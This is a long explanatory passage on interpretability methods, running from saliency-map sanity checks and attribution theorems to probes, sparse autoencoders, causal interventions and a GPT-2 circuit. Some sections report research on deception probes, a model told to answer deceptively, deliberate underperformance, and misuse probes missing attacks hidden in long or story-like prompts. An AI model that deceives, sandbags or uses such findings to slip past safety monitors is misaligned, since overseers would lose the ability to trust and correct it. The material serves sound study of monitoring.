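Researchers used to judge saliency maps largely by eye. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this can be misleading. They replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, a network trained to classify photographs, with random numbers, one block at a time, starting from the output. By the end the network had lost everything it had learned, so a map that explained its decisions should have changed.

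The maps from plain gradients changed, as did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at one of the network's last layers. But the maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed the same however many layers were random. So did the maps from Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM with Guided Backpropagation. Smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing gave the same results.

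In the Integrated Gradients map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of the model, but the positive and negative scores no longer matched the original ones. They explain that the method multiplies the gradient by the input, so the picture stays visible whatever the gradient is.

They also trained networks on data with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise the training images and did no better than chance on new ones. Their Guided Backpropagation maps still highlighted parts of the digits that a person might find reasonable. An edge detector, which involves no model, produced pictures much like some of the saliency maps, so a map can look plausible without being faithful to the model.

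Conclusions about particular methods are less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test results depend on the task. It used images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test. Results on photographs of a single object are harder to interpret, because a faithful map and a mere outline of the object could look alike.

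Sarpong and Commey consider such tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still give users none of the information they need. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes using random networks as a routine control, with researchers reporting only what a method finds in the trained network beyond what it finds in a random one. The title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which standard statistics seemed to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people.

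### What a score does not predict

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, in general, a reader cannot conclude from a positive score that raising the feature would raise the output, or from a score of zero that the model does not use the feature. Researchers studying clinical trials drew the second kind of conclusion when they took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured benefit of a cancer treatment.

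Their theorem covers every method with two properties. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the model's output minus the average output over the baseline. It is *linear* if, whenever a model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

The theorem also requires two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range in question. Second, the model could be any function in a rich family, including functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and are piecewise linear farther away. Neural networks of ordinary size satisfy the second assumption.

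Suppose someone wants to use the score to decide which of two behaviours the model has near an input, such as rising or falling with income. Let the sensitivity of their test be its chance of detecting one behaviour when it is there, and the specificity its chance of correctly ruling it out when it isn't, each for the least favourable model. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin does equally well.

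The proof's main idea can be shown with a model that uses only income. Linearity and completeness give every other feature a score of 0, so the score for income equals the output minus the average output. If the output is 0.6 and the average is 0.4, the score is 0.2. Near this applicant's income, the output of one such model could rise with income while the output of another falls. We can keep both averages at 0.4 by adjusting each model's outputs for people with very different incomes. Income then scores 0.2 in both models, but an applicant who wants a better result would need opposite advice for each.

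The theorem doesn't apply to yes/no features, but the loan model has a similar problem. The stricter model, which requires both a job and a home, gives the same scores of 1/2, 1/2 and 0 when our applicant is compared with one who has neither. But if our applicant lost the job, only the stricter model would reject the application.

A worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For one simple family of curves, the score's sign disagreed with the model's direction between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image, and tested whether one could tell from the scores which way to change a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did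 much better on tables, but every method was close to chance on images.

Researchers sometimes overstate the theorem. For example, *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both. Despite the theorem, scores are reliable for linear models, and gradients are reliable for small enough changes.

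Anyone who can run the model can change a feature and see how the output changes. Suppose the output never changes by more than the input does, and we want to know whether a change of up to 5% in one feature can move the output by more than 1%. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, five runs give a better than 90% chance of finding out. Testing combined changes to ten features takes about 20,000 runs.

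Some newer methods give up one or both properties. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues that completeness is too restrictive and keeps only linearity. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which scores the internal parts of a language model, has neither property. Its scores matter only relative to one another, so adding the same number to all of them would change nothing. The theorem doesn't apply to these methods, but that alone isn't evidence that their scores predict what a model will do.

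### Why attributions disagree

Attribution methods often rank the features of the same decision differently. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Sarpong and Commey reply that many such comparisons are between answers to different questions. In their view, a disagreement reveals something about the model only when the methods share a baseline and treat hidden features in the same way. *GRANITE* (2026) likewise traces disagreement to choices built into the methods, and shows that related features can cause it even in very simple models. Suppose a model approves all homeowners and nobody else. For a homeowner, independent sampling gives the home 1/2 and the postcode 0, while conditional sampling gives them 1/4 each.

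Some attribution methods cover part of an image and measure how much the model's output changes. Their scores can depend on how the researcher covers that part, so even a single method can give conflicting results. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) examined such methods on models that detect floods in radar images.

Feature attributions can also differ between models that make the same prediction. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of such models across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the pairs, the models' three most important features were not the same, and in 8.0% they had none in common. In census data, sex was sometimes among the top three features for one model but not for the other, so a fairness audit could flag only one of them.

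Retraining the same kind of model can have a similar effect. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also gave a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly related, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and free of ties. Retraining can produce two good models that rely on two related features in opposite orders, so a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them.

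Such instability needn't be an error, because different scores can each be correct for the model they describe. For example, a second training run might have produced a loan model that uses the postcode instead of the home. It would treat every real applicant as the first model does, but its scores, measured against an applicant with none of the features, would be 1/2 for the job, 0 for the home and 1/2 for the postcode.

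Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging attributions over at least 25 retrained models, which brings the rate of reversals below 1%. Averaging the attributions for the two loan models would give 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which matches neither model. The average is useful for learning what models trained on these data tend to rely on, but it doesn't explain a decision to an applicant, because only one model made that decision.

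### Manipulating the scores

Attribution scores that take unrealistic inputs into account can help a dishonest lender hide what a model does. Suppose a loan model approves anyone with at least two of three features: a home, an affluent postcode and a steady job. If every real applicant has both the home and the postcode or neither, the job never changes the decision. But when an applicant with all three features is compared with one who has none, each feature scores 1/3. The lender could in effect decide by postcode alone while showing customers scores that give a steady job equal weight.

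Kumar and colleagues report that in 2020 Slack and colleagues trained models that discriminated illegally among real people but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that a common version of SHAP creates. As a result, the explanations looked fair. Sarpong and Commey note that the same trick works against LIME.

Tampering with the input can also change the scores. Sarpong and Commey describe experiments in which barely visible changes to an image left the output almost the same but altered the saliency map drastically. This can happen because many networks compute a function made of flat pieces joined at angles. A small step across a join hardly changes the height, which is the output, but can abruptly change the slope, which is what a gradient map shows. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concludes that the output alone doesn't determine the attribution, since two very different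 maps can fit it equally well. A gradient map can be accurate about the slope both before and after the change, but few people who ask about a decision want to know the slope.

### Choosing a baseline to fit the question

Merrick and Taly defend attributions as answers to contrastive questions, where the baseline is the alternative the person has in mind. Sarpong and Commey add that scores should change with the baseline. They fault researchers only for not disclosing the baseline or for presenting their scores as the only right ones.

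This defence is strongest when the question is narrow. Suppose the applicant asks what difference the job made, and the baseline is the same person without a job. Only the job differs, so completeness assigns it the whole difference in output. It scores 0 under the actual rule and 1 under the stricter rule that requires both a job and a home. The scores distinguish two models that looked identical when the baseline had none of the features. This doesn't contradict Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, because the question is only about the two inputs being compared.

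Shapley's formula isn't necessary for a question like this, though, because running the model twice gives the same answer. The formula is useful when many features differ at once. A developer might compare a refused applicant with a typical approved one, find that 4 of the 40 features account for most of the difference in the model's output, and test those 4 directly.

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten things that a study should report with its attributions. Here it is for the comparison between the loan applicant and someone with none of the features:

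| What to report | For the loan |
|---|---|
| Model and output | The rule "job or home", with approval as 1 and refusal as 0 |
| What counts as a feature | Job, home and postcode, each scored separately |
| Baseline | An applicant with none of the three |
| Treatment of hidden features | Each takes the baseline's value |
| Path or sampling of orders | All six orders |
| Mathematical properties | Shapley's four conditions |
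| Approximation and randomness | None, because the calculation is exact |
| Sanity check | With the rule "affluent postcode only", the scores become 0, 0 and 1 |
| Faithfulness or stability | Removing both the job and the home reverses the decision; removing the postcode doesn't |
| Known weaknesses | Some inputs never occur, and the scores don't show whether one feature would be enough |

The checklist is meant for researchers, who need most of these details to repeat the calculation. An applicant needs to know the baseline and the answer to the most likely follow-up question, which the scores can't provide: "Compared with someone who has no steady job, no home and a less affluent postcode, your job and your home contributed equally, and either would have been enough."

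## What does a correlation found in a model show?

A correlation shows that two things vary together. The loan model approves every applicant from an affluent postcode but only half of the others. On the usual scale, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 a perfect one, the correlation between postcode and approval is

(1/2 − 1/2 × 3/4) / √(1/4 × 3/16) ≈ 0.58.

The top line is the share of applicants who have both the postcode and an approval, minus the share we would expect if the two were unrelated. The bottom line adjusts for how much each varies.

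The job and the home each have exactly the same correlation with approval, so these figures can't reveal that the model ignores the postcode.

Researchers also look for correlations inside networks, between the activations and properties such as grammar, truth or harmful intent. The same problem occurs there.

### Probes

A probe is a small model that predicts a property from another model's activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest kind works like this:

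1. Researchers collect prompts and label each one as an attack or as harmless.
2. They run the prompts through the language model and record the activations at one of its middle layers. This gives a list of numbers for each token.
3. The probe multiplies each number in the list by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for the token. It then averages the scores over the whole prompt.
4. A training procedure adjusts the probe's weights until attacks tend to score high and harmless prompts low. The language model itself doesn't change.
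5. Researchers use a second set of prompts to choose the score at which the probe should raise an alarm, and a third set to count its errors.

Many studies report a probe's AUROC instead of its errors. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUROC of 1.

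A probe can predict the applicant's postcode from the loan model's only activation, h = J + H, even though the model doesn't use the postcode in its calculation. This works because h includes H, which records whether the applicant has a home, and the applicants with homes are the ones with affluent postcodes. If h is 0, the applicant has no home and so no affluent postcode. If h is 2, the applicant has both. If h is 1, the postcode is equally likely to be affluent or not. A probe that answers "affluent" whenever h is at least 1 is therefore right for 75% of applicants, and using h itself as the score gives an AUROC of 0.875.

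Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the same distinction for language models that refuse harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusals from a layer's activations, researchers can say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it, because an earlier layer may contain something else that affects both the activations and the refusal.

### Sparse autoencoders and their labels

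A probe finds only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no such list. It is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few internal features from a large learned set:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x is the list of activations, each d is a direction that stands for one internal feature, and each z is the strength of that feature for the current token. Most of the z values are zero. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) give the standard training objective, which is to make the average of

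‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|)

as small as possible, where x̂ is the rewritten version of x. The first part penalises inaccurate copies. The second penalises using many internal features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. For one small language model, the researchers trained autoencoders with 73,728 internal features, typically allowing a few hundred or fewer to be active for any token.

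The internal features come without labels, so researchers have a language model write them. Korznikov and colleagues gave the model up to 15 of the texts that activated a feature most strongly and asked for a short label describing what they had in common. They then took 100 other texts, half of which activated the feature. A second copy of the language model read the label and predicted whether each text activated the feature. The label's score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives about 0.5.

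A high score shows that the label predicts when the internal feature is active. According to Joshi and colleagues, it doesn't confirm that the feature has any causal role in the model.

Labels are also worse at prediction than such scores suggest. EleutherAI, a research group, tested labels for an autoencoder with 131,000 internal features, of which about 50 are active at a time. A language model given the labels usually identified fewer than half of the active features. It correctly classified about 90% of the inactive ones, but the other 10% amounted to some 13,000 false alarms. EleutherAI estimates that a usable description of the layer would need to classify at least 99.9% of inactive features correctly. A test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts hides most of these false alarms. Even when the language model knew that a feature was active, its predictions of how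 strongly it was active had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the real values.

Nobody knows what a network's true internal features are, so it is hard to check whether an autoencoder has found them. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions. In the more realistic of two versions, some directions occurred far more often than others. Four autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in these activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. Reconstructing activations well is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features, since other sets of directions can fit about as well.

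### Random networks as a control

A search for correlations can easily turn up false ones. In a 2009 scan, a dead salmon's brain seemed to respond to what the salmon was shown. Brain scans divide the brain into thousands of small volumes, and researchers test each for a relationship with what the subject sees. At the usual 5% threshold, a thousand tests on pure noise will produce about 50 apparent findings. The salmon seemed to respond because the analysis did not correct for the number of tests.

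*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, first released in December 2025, repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model from Google. The researchers gave BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Some patterns in its activations still correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than guessing would.

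Correcting for the number of tests would remove the first result, as the paper acknowledges. The probe is a harder case, because it can truly beat guessing on a random network. Bad reviews contain words such as "awful", and even a random network turns different words into different activations, so the probe only has to learn which activations go with which kind of review.

Random networks are therefore a fairer comparison than guessing. For the paper's test, researchers train the same kind of probe on B copies of the network, each with new random weights, and count the number k that do at least as well as the probe on the trained network. The p-value is

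p = (k + 1) / (B + 1).

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

In a larger test with 1,000 film-review sentences, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was distinguishably better than the random networks. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishably better than the random networks.

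A third test used the names of places. Earlier research had found that probes could read a place's latitude and longitude from a language model's activations, which looked like evidence of an internal map. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, the numbers that represent each token before the first layer already accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%. The trained layers raised it slightly, and the last ones did clearly better than the random layers. The layers had learned something about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

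A layer that fails this test may still contain the information, and the network may still use it. The failure means only that the probe's accuracy isn't evidence that the layers learned to compute the information during training.

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They labelled and scored 100 features from each autoencoder. To score a label, they marked words in a text and asked a language model whether the marks fit the label. In the largest model, the average scores for the trained and random versions overlapped.

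One internal feature of the fully random version got a label about the word "vegetables" and an AUROC of 0.960. Another, labeled "Polite expressions of gratitude", scored 0.946, although the sample texts contained no thanks and the feature activated on the letters "cou" in words such as "couple".

The vegetables label is accurate. The random network had learned nothing about vegetables, but it represented the word with a distinct pattern, which the autoencoder found. The correlation is real, but it comes from the text rather than from anything the network learned. In a further control, Heap and colleagues replaced each word with new random noise every time it appeared, and the scores fell nearly to chance.

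Another measure did separate trained from random networks. Features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words, and some of these features still had accurate labels. Features of the random networks mostly responded to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score can't show that autoencoders have succeeded on trained models, but they don't conclude that autoencoders fail on them.

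Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. When they forced its directions to stay close to random starting points, the labels scored 0.87, against 0.90 for normal training. Training could still adjust those directions somewhat, and stricter versions scored lower. When the researchers fixed at random which contexts would activate each feature, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. Training therefore does affect the scores, but high scores are too easy to get.

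### Information present and information used

One earlier remedy for misleading probes is the control task, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019. As *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains, a probe can do well just by memorising words. In a control task, researchers give each word a random label, so that "dog" might always be type A and "table" type B, and train the probe to predict these labels. If the probe does almost as well on the random labels as on real parts of speech, its success with grammar may come mostly from memorisation.

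Control tasks test whether a probe's accuracy depends too much on what the probe itself learned, but not whether the network uses the information the probe finds. Yanai Elazar and colleagues proposed a removal test for this in 2021, in which researchers delete the directions in the activations that a probe relies on and see whether the network does its task any worse. This is an intervention, one level above correlation on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. Elazar and colleagues found that how well a probe reads a property does not necessarily reflect how much the property matters to the task.

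Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied small networks that complete sequences of nested brackets, such as ([{}]). A natural way to do this is to track the depth, which is the number of brackets still open. A probe predicted the depth from the activations, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true values on the harder versions of the task. But deleting the directions the probe relied on did not reduce the networks' accuracy.

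The networks instead depended on the link from each closing bracket back to the bracket it had to match, which received almost all of the attention at that step. When Sharma and colleagues blocked that one link, accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 point when they blocked a random link.

Further experiments suggested that the deleted directions do help determine where the network looks, so we can't conclude that the networks never used the depth. A removal that changes nothing shows that the network can do without the information in that place.

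A removal that changes the output can mislead as well. The loan model has only one activation, h, so deleting what it reveals about the postcode also deletes what it reveals about the job and the home. If h were set to its average value, 1, for every applicant, the model would approve everybody. A quarter of the decisions would change, and the model would seem to use the postcode. A removal test therefore has to delete all of the target information and nothing else, which is difficult when the network stores several things together.

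Probes for truth have a similar gap. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that uses the activations of Gemma-2-9B, another Google language model, to predict whether a statement is true. The model had been told to answer deceptively. Using a sparse autoencoder, the researchers listed the internal features that the probe relied on most and those that the model's answer was most sensitive to. Only about 12% of the features were on both lists.

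Removing the shared features reversed the model's true-or-false answer for 13–27% of statements, depending on the number removed. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe reversed about 6%, and removing the same number of random features reversed 1%. Nearly all the reversals were from "true" to "false", and the model did not become more accurate, so even the shared features did not simply control whether the model was honest.

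The size of the gap depends on the model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether probes could find the broader category a concept belongs to. They could in all four models, but in one, the directions they found had only a weak effect on the model's words.

### What correlations are good for

Someone who wants to predict an outcome may not need to know its cause. A broker who knows only loan applicants' postcodes can promise approval to half of them and be right every time. An auditor who compares approval rates between postcodes doesn't need to know the cause either.

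Using a correlation also takes little extra computation, because the language model already computes the activations that a probe uses. Kramár and colleagues report that their probes were about as accurate as having a language model check every prompt, with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. They got the lowest error by having the probe decide the clear cases and pass the remaining 8% or so of prompts to the language model. Google now uses probes in Gemini to detect misuse. These probes only need to flag misuse when it occurs, which they can do without explaining why the model would have helped an attacker.

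Correlations can also suggest what to test. Tiwari and colleagues picked 16 of 16,384 internal features by combining the probe's weights with how strongly each feature was active. Removing these 16 reversed 17.6% of the answers. The probe made the search much smaller, but the researchers still had to remove features to find out which ones mattered.

### When the correlation breaks

A correlation lasts only as long as the circumstances that produce it. Suppose the bank opens a branch in a town where homeowners are equally common in every postcode. Although the loan model hasn't changed, the correlation between postcode and approval drops to zero there, and the probe that predicted the postcode from h does no better than chance.

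Probes for language models can fail just as suddenly. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise malicious prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets, but usually less than 45% accurate on malicious prompts from other datasets. In one case, the probe missed every malicious prompt.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues made the malicious prompts harmless but kept their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged most of them as malicious. When the researchers rephrased the harmless versions, the probes classified most of them as harmless. The probes also wrongly flagged innocent uses of violent words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). Simple word counts did nearly as well as the probes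 on the original data, so much of what the probes detected was probably phrasing and vocabulary.

Kramár and colleagues found that probes can also fail when prompts are long. Their simplest probe missed 14% of attacks in short prompts but 99% of those hidden in very long ones, because averaging over so many tokens dilutes the signal. A redesigned probe, based on the most suspicious stretch of ten tokens, missed only 3% of the long attacks. It still missed 42% of attacks that a language model had disguised as stories, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% when it checked those same prompts directly.

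Probes for deception depend heavily on the kind of deception in their training data. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five probes had a perfect AUROC of 1 on familiar data, but the best reached only 0.722 on new data. In the training examples, the honest and deceptive answers were identical, and only the instructions differed. The probes generally did well on a new dataset built the same way, and much worse on one where the deception was in the answer itself. They may have learned to detect an instruction to deceive.

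A probe can fail on new data even when the model's activations contain the relevant information. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on three other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two datasets about insider trading, and 0.606 on one where the model deliberately underperformed. Probes trained on the new datasets scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the activations did distinguish honest from deceptive answers. The first probe had relied on directions that worked only for role-play.

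Yoo and Skapars then asked a language model to describe 100 directions in the activations and judge which were likely to work on other datasets. A new probe, trained on the same role-play data but limited to the 19 best candidates, raised the score from 0.706 to 0.881 on one of the insider-trading sets, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on the underperformance set. The descriptions helped to pick out more reliable correlations, but testing on new datasets was needed to show how reliable they were.

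## How is a causal claim about a model established?

We can test whether the postcode affects the loan model's decisions by changing only the postcode. The model takes three yes/no features, so it has eight possible inputs, which form four pairs that differ only in the postcode. The model gives the same decision for both inputs in every pair, so the postcode has no effect on approval, even though the two are correlated.

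An intervention sets part of an input or a model to a chosen value. The results can be summarised as an average causal effect, which *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (Khademi and Honavar, 2020) estimates for each input of a model. For a yes/no feature, this is the average output when the feature is set to 1 for everybody, minus the average output when it is set to 0 for everybody. The loan model would approve all applicants if they all had steady jobs, but only the half who own homes if nobody had one, so the average effect of having a steady job is 1/2. Owning a home also has an average effect of 1/2, and the postcode has no effect.

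The bank's records couldn't have settled this, because every homeowner in them lives in an affluent postcode. To separate the two features, someone has to run the model on a made-up applicant. This is easy because a model can process the same input repeatedly with one thing changed. Such a comparison is often impossible with people. A patient, for example, either has an operation or doesn't, so nobody can observe both outcomes. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) points out that researchers can observe and change anything in a neural network. The hard part is finding the regularities that matter among all the details.

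### Three levels of causal question

Pearl's ladder has three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Joshi and colleagues apply it to a language model that refuses harmful requests:

| Level | Question | What the evidence permits us to say | What it doesn't permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go together with refusal? | Refusal can be predicted from this layer. | This layer represents or computes refusal. |
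| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusals under the conditions tested. | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals). |
| Counterfactual | The model answered one particular harmful prompt. What change to its activations would have made it refuse? | On this run, that change would have caused a refusal. | The same change would work on other prompts. |

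Evidence from one level doesn't support a claim at the next. In the loan case, association and intervention even give different numbers. Writing Pr for probability,

Pr(approval | P = 1) = 1, but Pr(approval | do(P = 1)) = 3/4.

In Pearl's notation, "do" means setting a value instead of observing it. The model approves everyone who has an affluent postcode, but if we gave everyone an affluent postcode, the approval rate would stay at three quarters.

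An average effect doesn't settle a counterfactual question about one person either. The job has an average effect of 1/2, but the applicant with all three features would still have got the loan without the job, because the home was enough.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims about language models largely unverifiable, partly because someone has to specify what stays fixed. This seems too strict for a claim about changing one activation, since anyone with access to the network can run the same prompt again with that activation changed and see what happens. Their objection applies better to a claim such as "without its concept of harm, the model would have answered", because nobody knows exactly which activations to change.

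In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on the inner workings of models, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take about half to mean more than the evidence supported. For example, researchers would change a component, see an effect and call the component "the circuit" for a behaviour. Joshi and colleagues blame the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable findings.

### From inputs to components

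Changing the inputs shows which of them matter, but not how the model uses them. A different loan model might check for a job first and check the home only if there is no job. It would make the same decisions as ours for all eight inputs. To tell the two models apart, we have to intervene on the steps between input and output.

One such intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with an uninformative value. The simplest value is zero. Another is the component's average output over a set of reference inputs, which removes whatever varies among those inputs and keeps what they have in common.

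The choice of replacement value can change the result. Setting h to its average changes a quarter of the loan model's decisions, while setting it to 0 changes three quarters, because the model then refuses everyone. The unit therefore seems three times as important in the second test. Zero is also an arbitrary value, and later parts of a network may depend on a component's usual output. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, add that zeros or random noise can put a network into a state far from any it normally enters.

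Patching replaces an activation with one that the same network computed for another input. Here is how it works in the loan model:

1. We run an applicant with no job, no home and no affluent postcode. The hidden unit computes h = 0, and the model refuses.
2. We run an applicant who has a job but no home. This time h = 1, and the model approves.
3. We run the first applicant again, but replace h with the 1 from the second run. The model approves.

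The input still describes someone with nothing, so the new value of h alone turns the refusal into an approval. The opposite swap, which puts h = 0 into the second applicant's run, turns the approval into a refusal. Together, the swaps show that the job affects the decision through h.

If patching a component restores a behaviour, the component is sufficient for that behaviour in that setting. If patching it destroys the behaviour, the component is necessary there. In larger networks the two tests can give different results, since a component can be sufficient but not necessary when another part of the network can produce the same behaviour.

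Researchers can also choose how widely a patch spreads. If they replace a component's whole output, every later component that reads it receives the new value. They can instead patch a single connection so that only one later component receives the new value, which helps them trace the route an effect takes to the model's output.

### Matching a network to a simpler causal model

The swap in the loan model shows that h matters, but not what it stands for. Swapping in a value of 1 from an applicant with a home and no job would have had the same effect. Geiger and colleagues therefore test an explicit hypothesis about what each part of a network stores. They write the hypothesis as a small causal model, match each variable in it to a part of the network, and make the same swap in both. They call this swap an interchange intervention.

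One example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is a causal model in which the network first computes S = x + y at some location L, and then adds z. For the input (1, 2, 3), the answer is 6. For the input (4, 5, 6), S is 9. If we insert that value into the causal model's run on (1, 2, 3), it outputs 9 + 3 = 12. If the hypothesis is right, the network should also output 12 on (1, 2, 3) when we replace its activations at L with those from (4, 5, 6).

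A match requires this to work for every pair of inputs a and a′:

C[S ← a′](a) = N[L ← a′](a)

The left side is the causal model's output for a when S is set to the value it takes for a′. The right side is the network's output for a when the activations at L are replaced with those from its run on a′. Under the hypothesis, the network also stores z somewhere, and that location has to pass the same test. If the outputs match in every test, the causal model is an *abstraction* of the network. It can have far fewer parts and connections than the network and still correctly describe how the stored values affect the output.

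This test can reject an explanation that predicts every decision correctly. Someone might think that the loan model's hidden unit stores only whether the applicant has a job, and that the model uses the information about the home later. We take the unit's activation from an applicant with only a home and insert it into the run of an applicant with neither a job nor a home. The hypothesis predicts a refusal, because the inserted activation would indicate no job and the second applicant has no home. The loan model approves, because the inserted value is h = 1.

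*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) uses a graded score called interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that give the same output in the causal model and the network. Job and home can combine in four ways, so there are 16 ordered pairs of applicants to test. The hypothesis about the job matches the network on 12 of the 16 swaps, or 75%. The correct hypothesis, that the unit stores J + H, matches on all 16.

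The hypothesis that the unit stores whether the applicant has at least one of the two also gets a perfect score, because the model treats 1 and 2 alike. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that an explanation is the only one that fits. The score also depends on which inputs are tested, since the mistaken postcode rule would pass every swap between the bank's real applicants.

Geiger and colleagues tried the method on networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences contained words such as "every", "no" and "not every", which make the task hard. A network based on BERT got 88% right, and its activations partly matched a logical model that compares corresponding phrases and combines the results. A simpler network got 46% right and showed no such match. A probe couldn't have established that the BERT-based network used this structure.

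A large network may spread a variable over several of its parts. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines swaps for such variables, and *Interpretability at Scale* applies methods of this kind to the language model Alpaca.

### A circuit in GPT-2

A circuit is a part of a network that researchers hold responsible for a particular behaviour. One of the best-studied examples comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022), which examined how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary".

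The model gives every possible next token a score. Wang and colleagues subtracted the other name's score from the right name's score. Over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

They looked for the cause among the model's 144 attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Working backwards from the output, they reran each sentence and replaced what the heads sent directly to the output, one head at a time. The replacement came from a sentence with the same template but three unrelated names, so it kept the grammar but lost the information about who was who. For three late heads, this greatly reduced the lead. These heads attended mostly to "Mary" and copied the name they attended to.

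Wang and colleagues then looked for what directed these heads to "Mary" and found four earlier heads that steer them away from "John". Those four use signals from still earlier heads that detect the repeated name. Together, the circuit finds the names, drops the one that appears twice and outputs the other. It contains 26 heads, including some that reduce the lead and some that take over only when the main copying heads are missing.

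Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways:

| Criterion | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: is the circuit sufficient? | Replace the heads outside the circuit with their averages over sentences with three unrelated names. | The lead is within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit achieves 87% of its performance. |
| Completeness: is anything missing? | Remove the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and compare the leads. | The leads stay close for random sets and for whole groups of heads, but differ by up to 3.09 for sets that a targeted search found. |
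| Minimality: is anything superfluous? | For each head, look for a set of other removals that makes it matter. | Every head changes the lead by at least 1% of its original value. |

Completeness is needed because a sufficient circuit can leave out parts that the model also uses. Wang and colleagues found that a smaller circuit without the backup heads was about as faithful as the full circuit, but it matched the model much less closely when they removed whole groups of heads from both. The full circuit passed that test but failed a harder one. When some sets of heads were removed, the circuit and the model differed by 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original lead, so the circuit predicts very poorly how the model behaves without those heads.

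The circuit did help Wang and colleagues predict a weakness. If the model finds the answer by dropping the repeated name, a second mention of "Mary" should cause more errors. When they added a sentence mentioning Mary again, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% before. An extra mention of "John" had no such effect.

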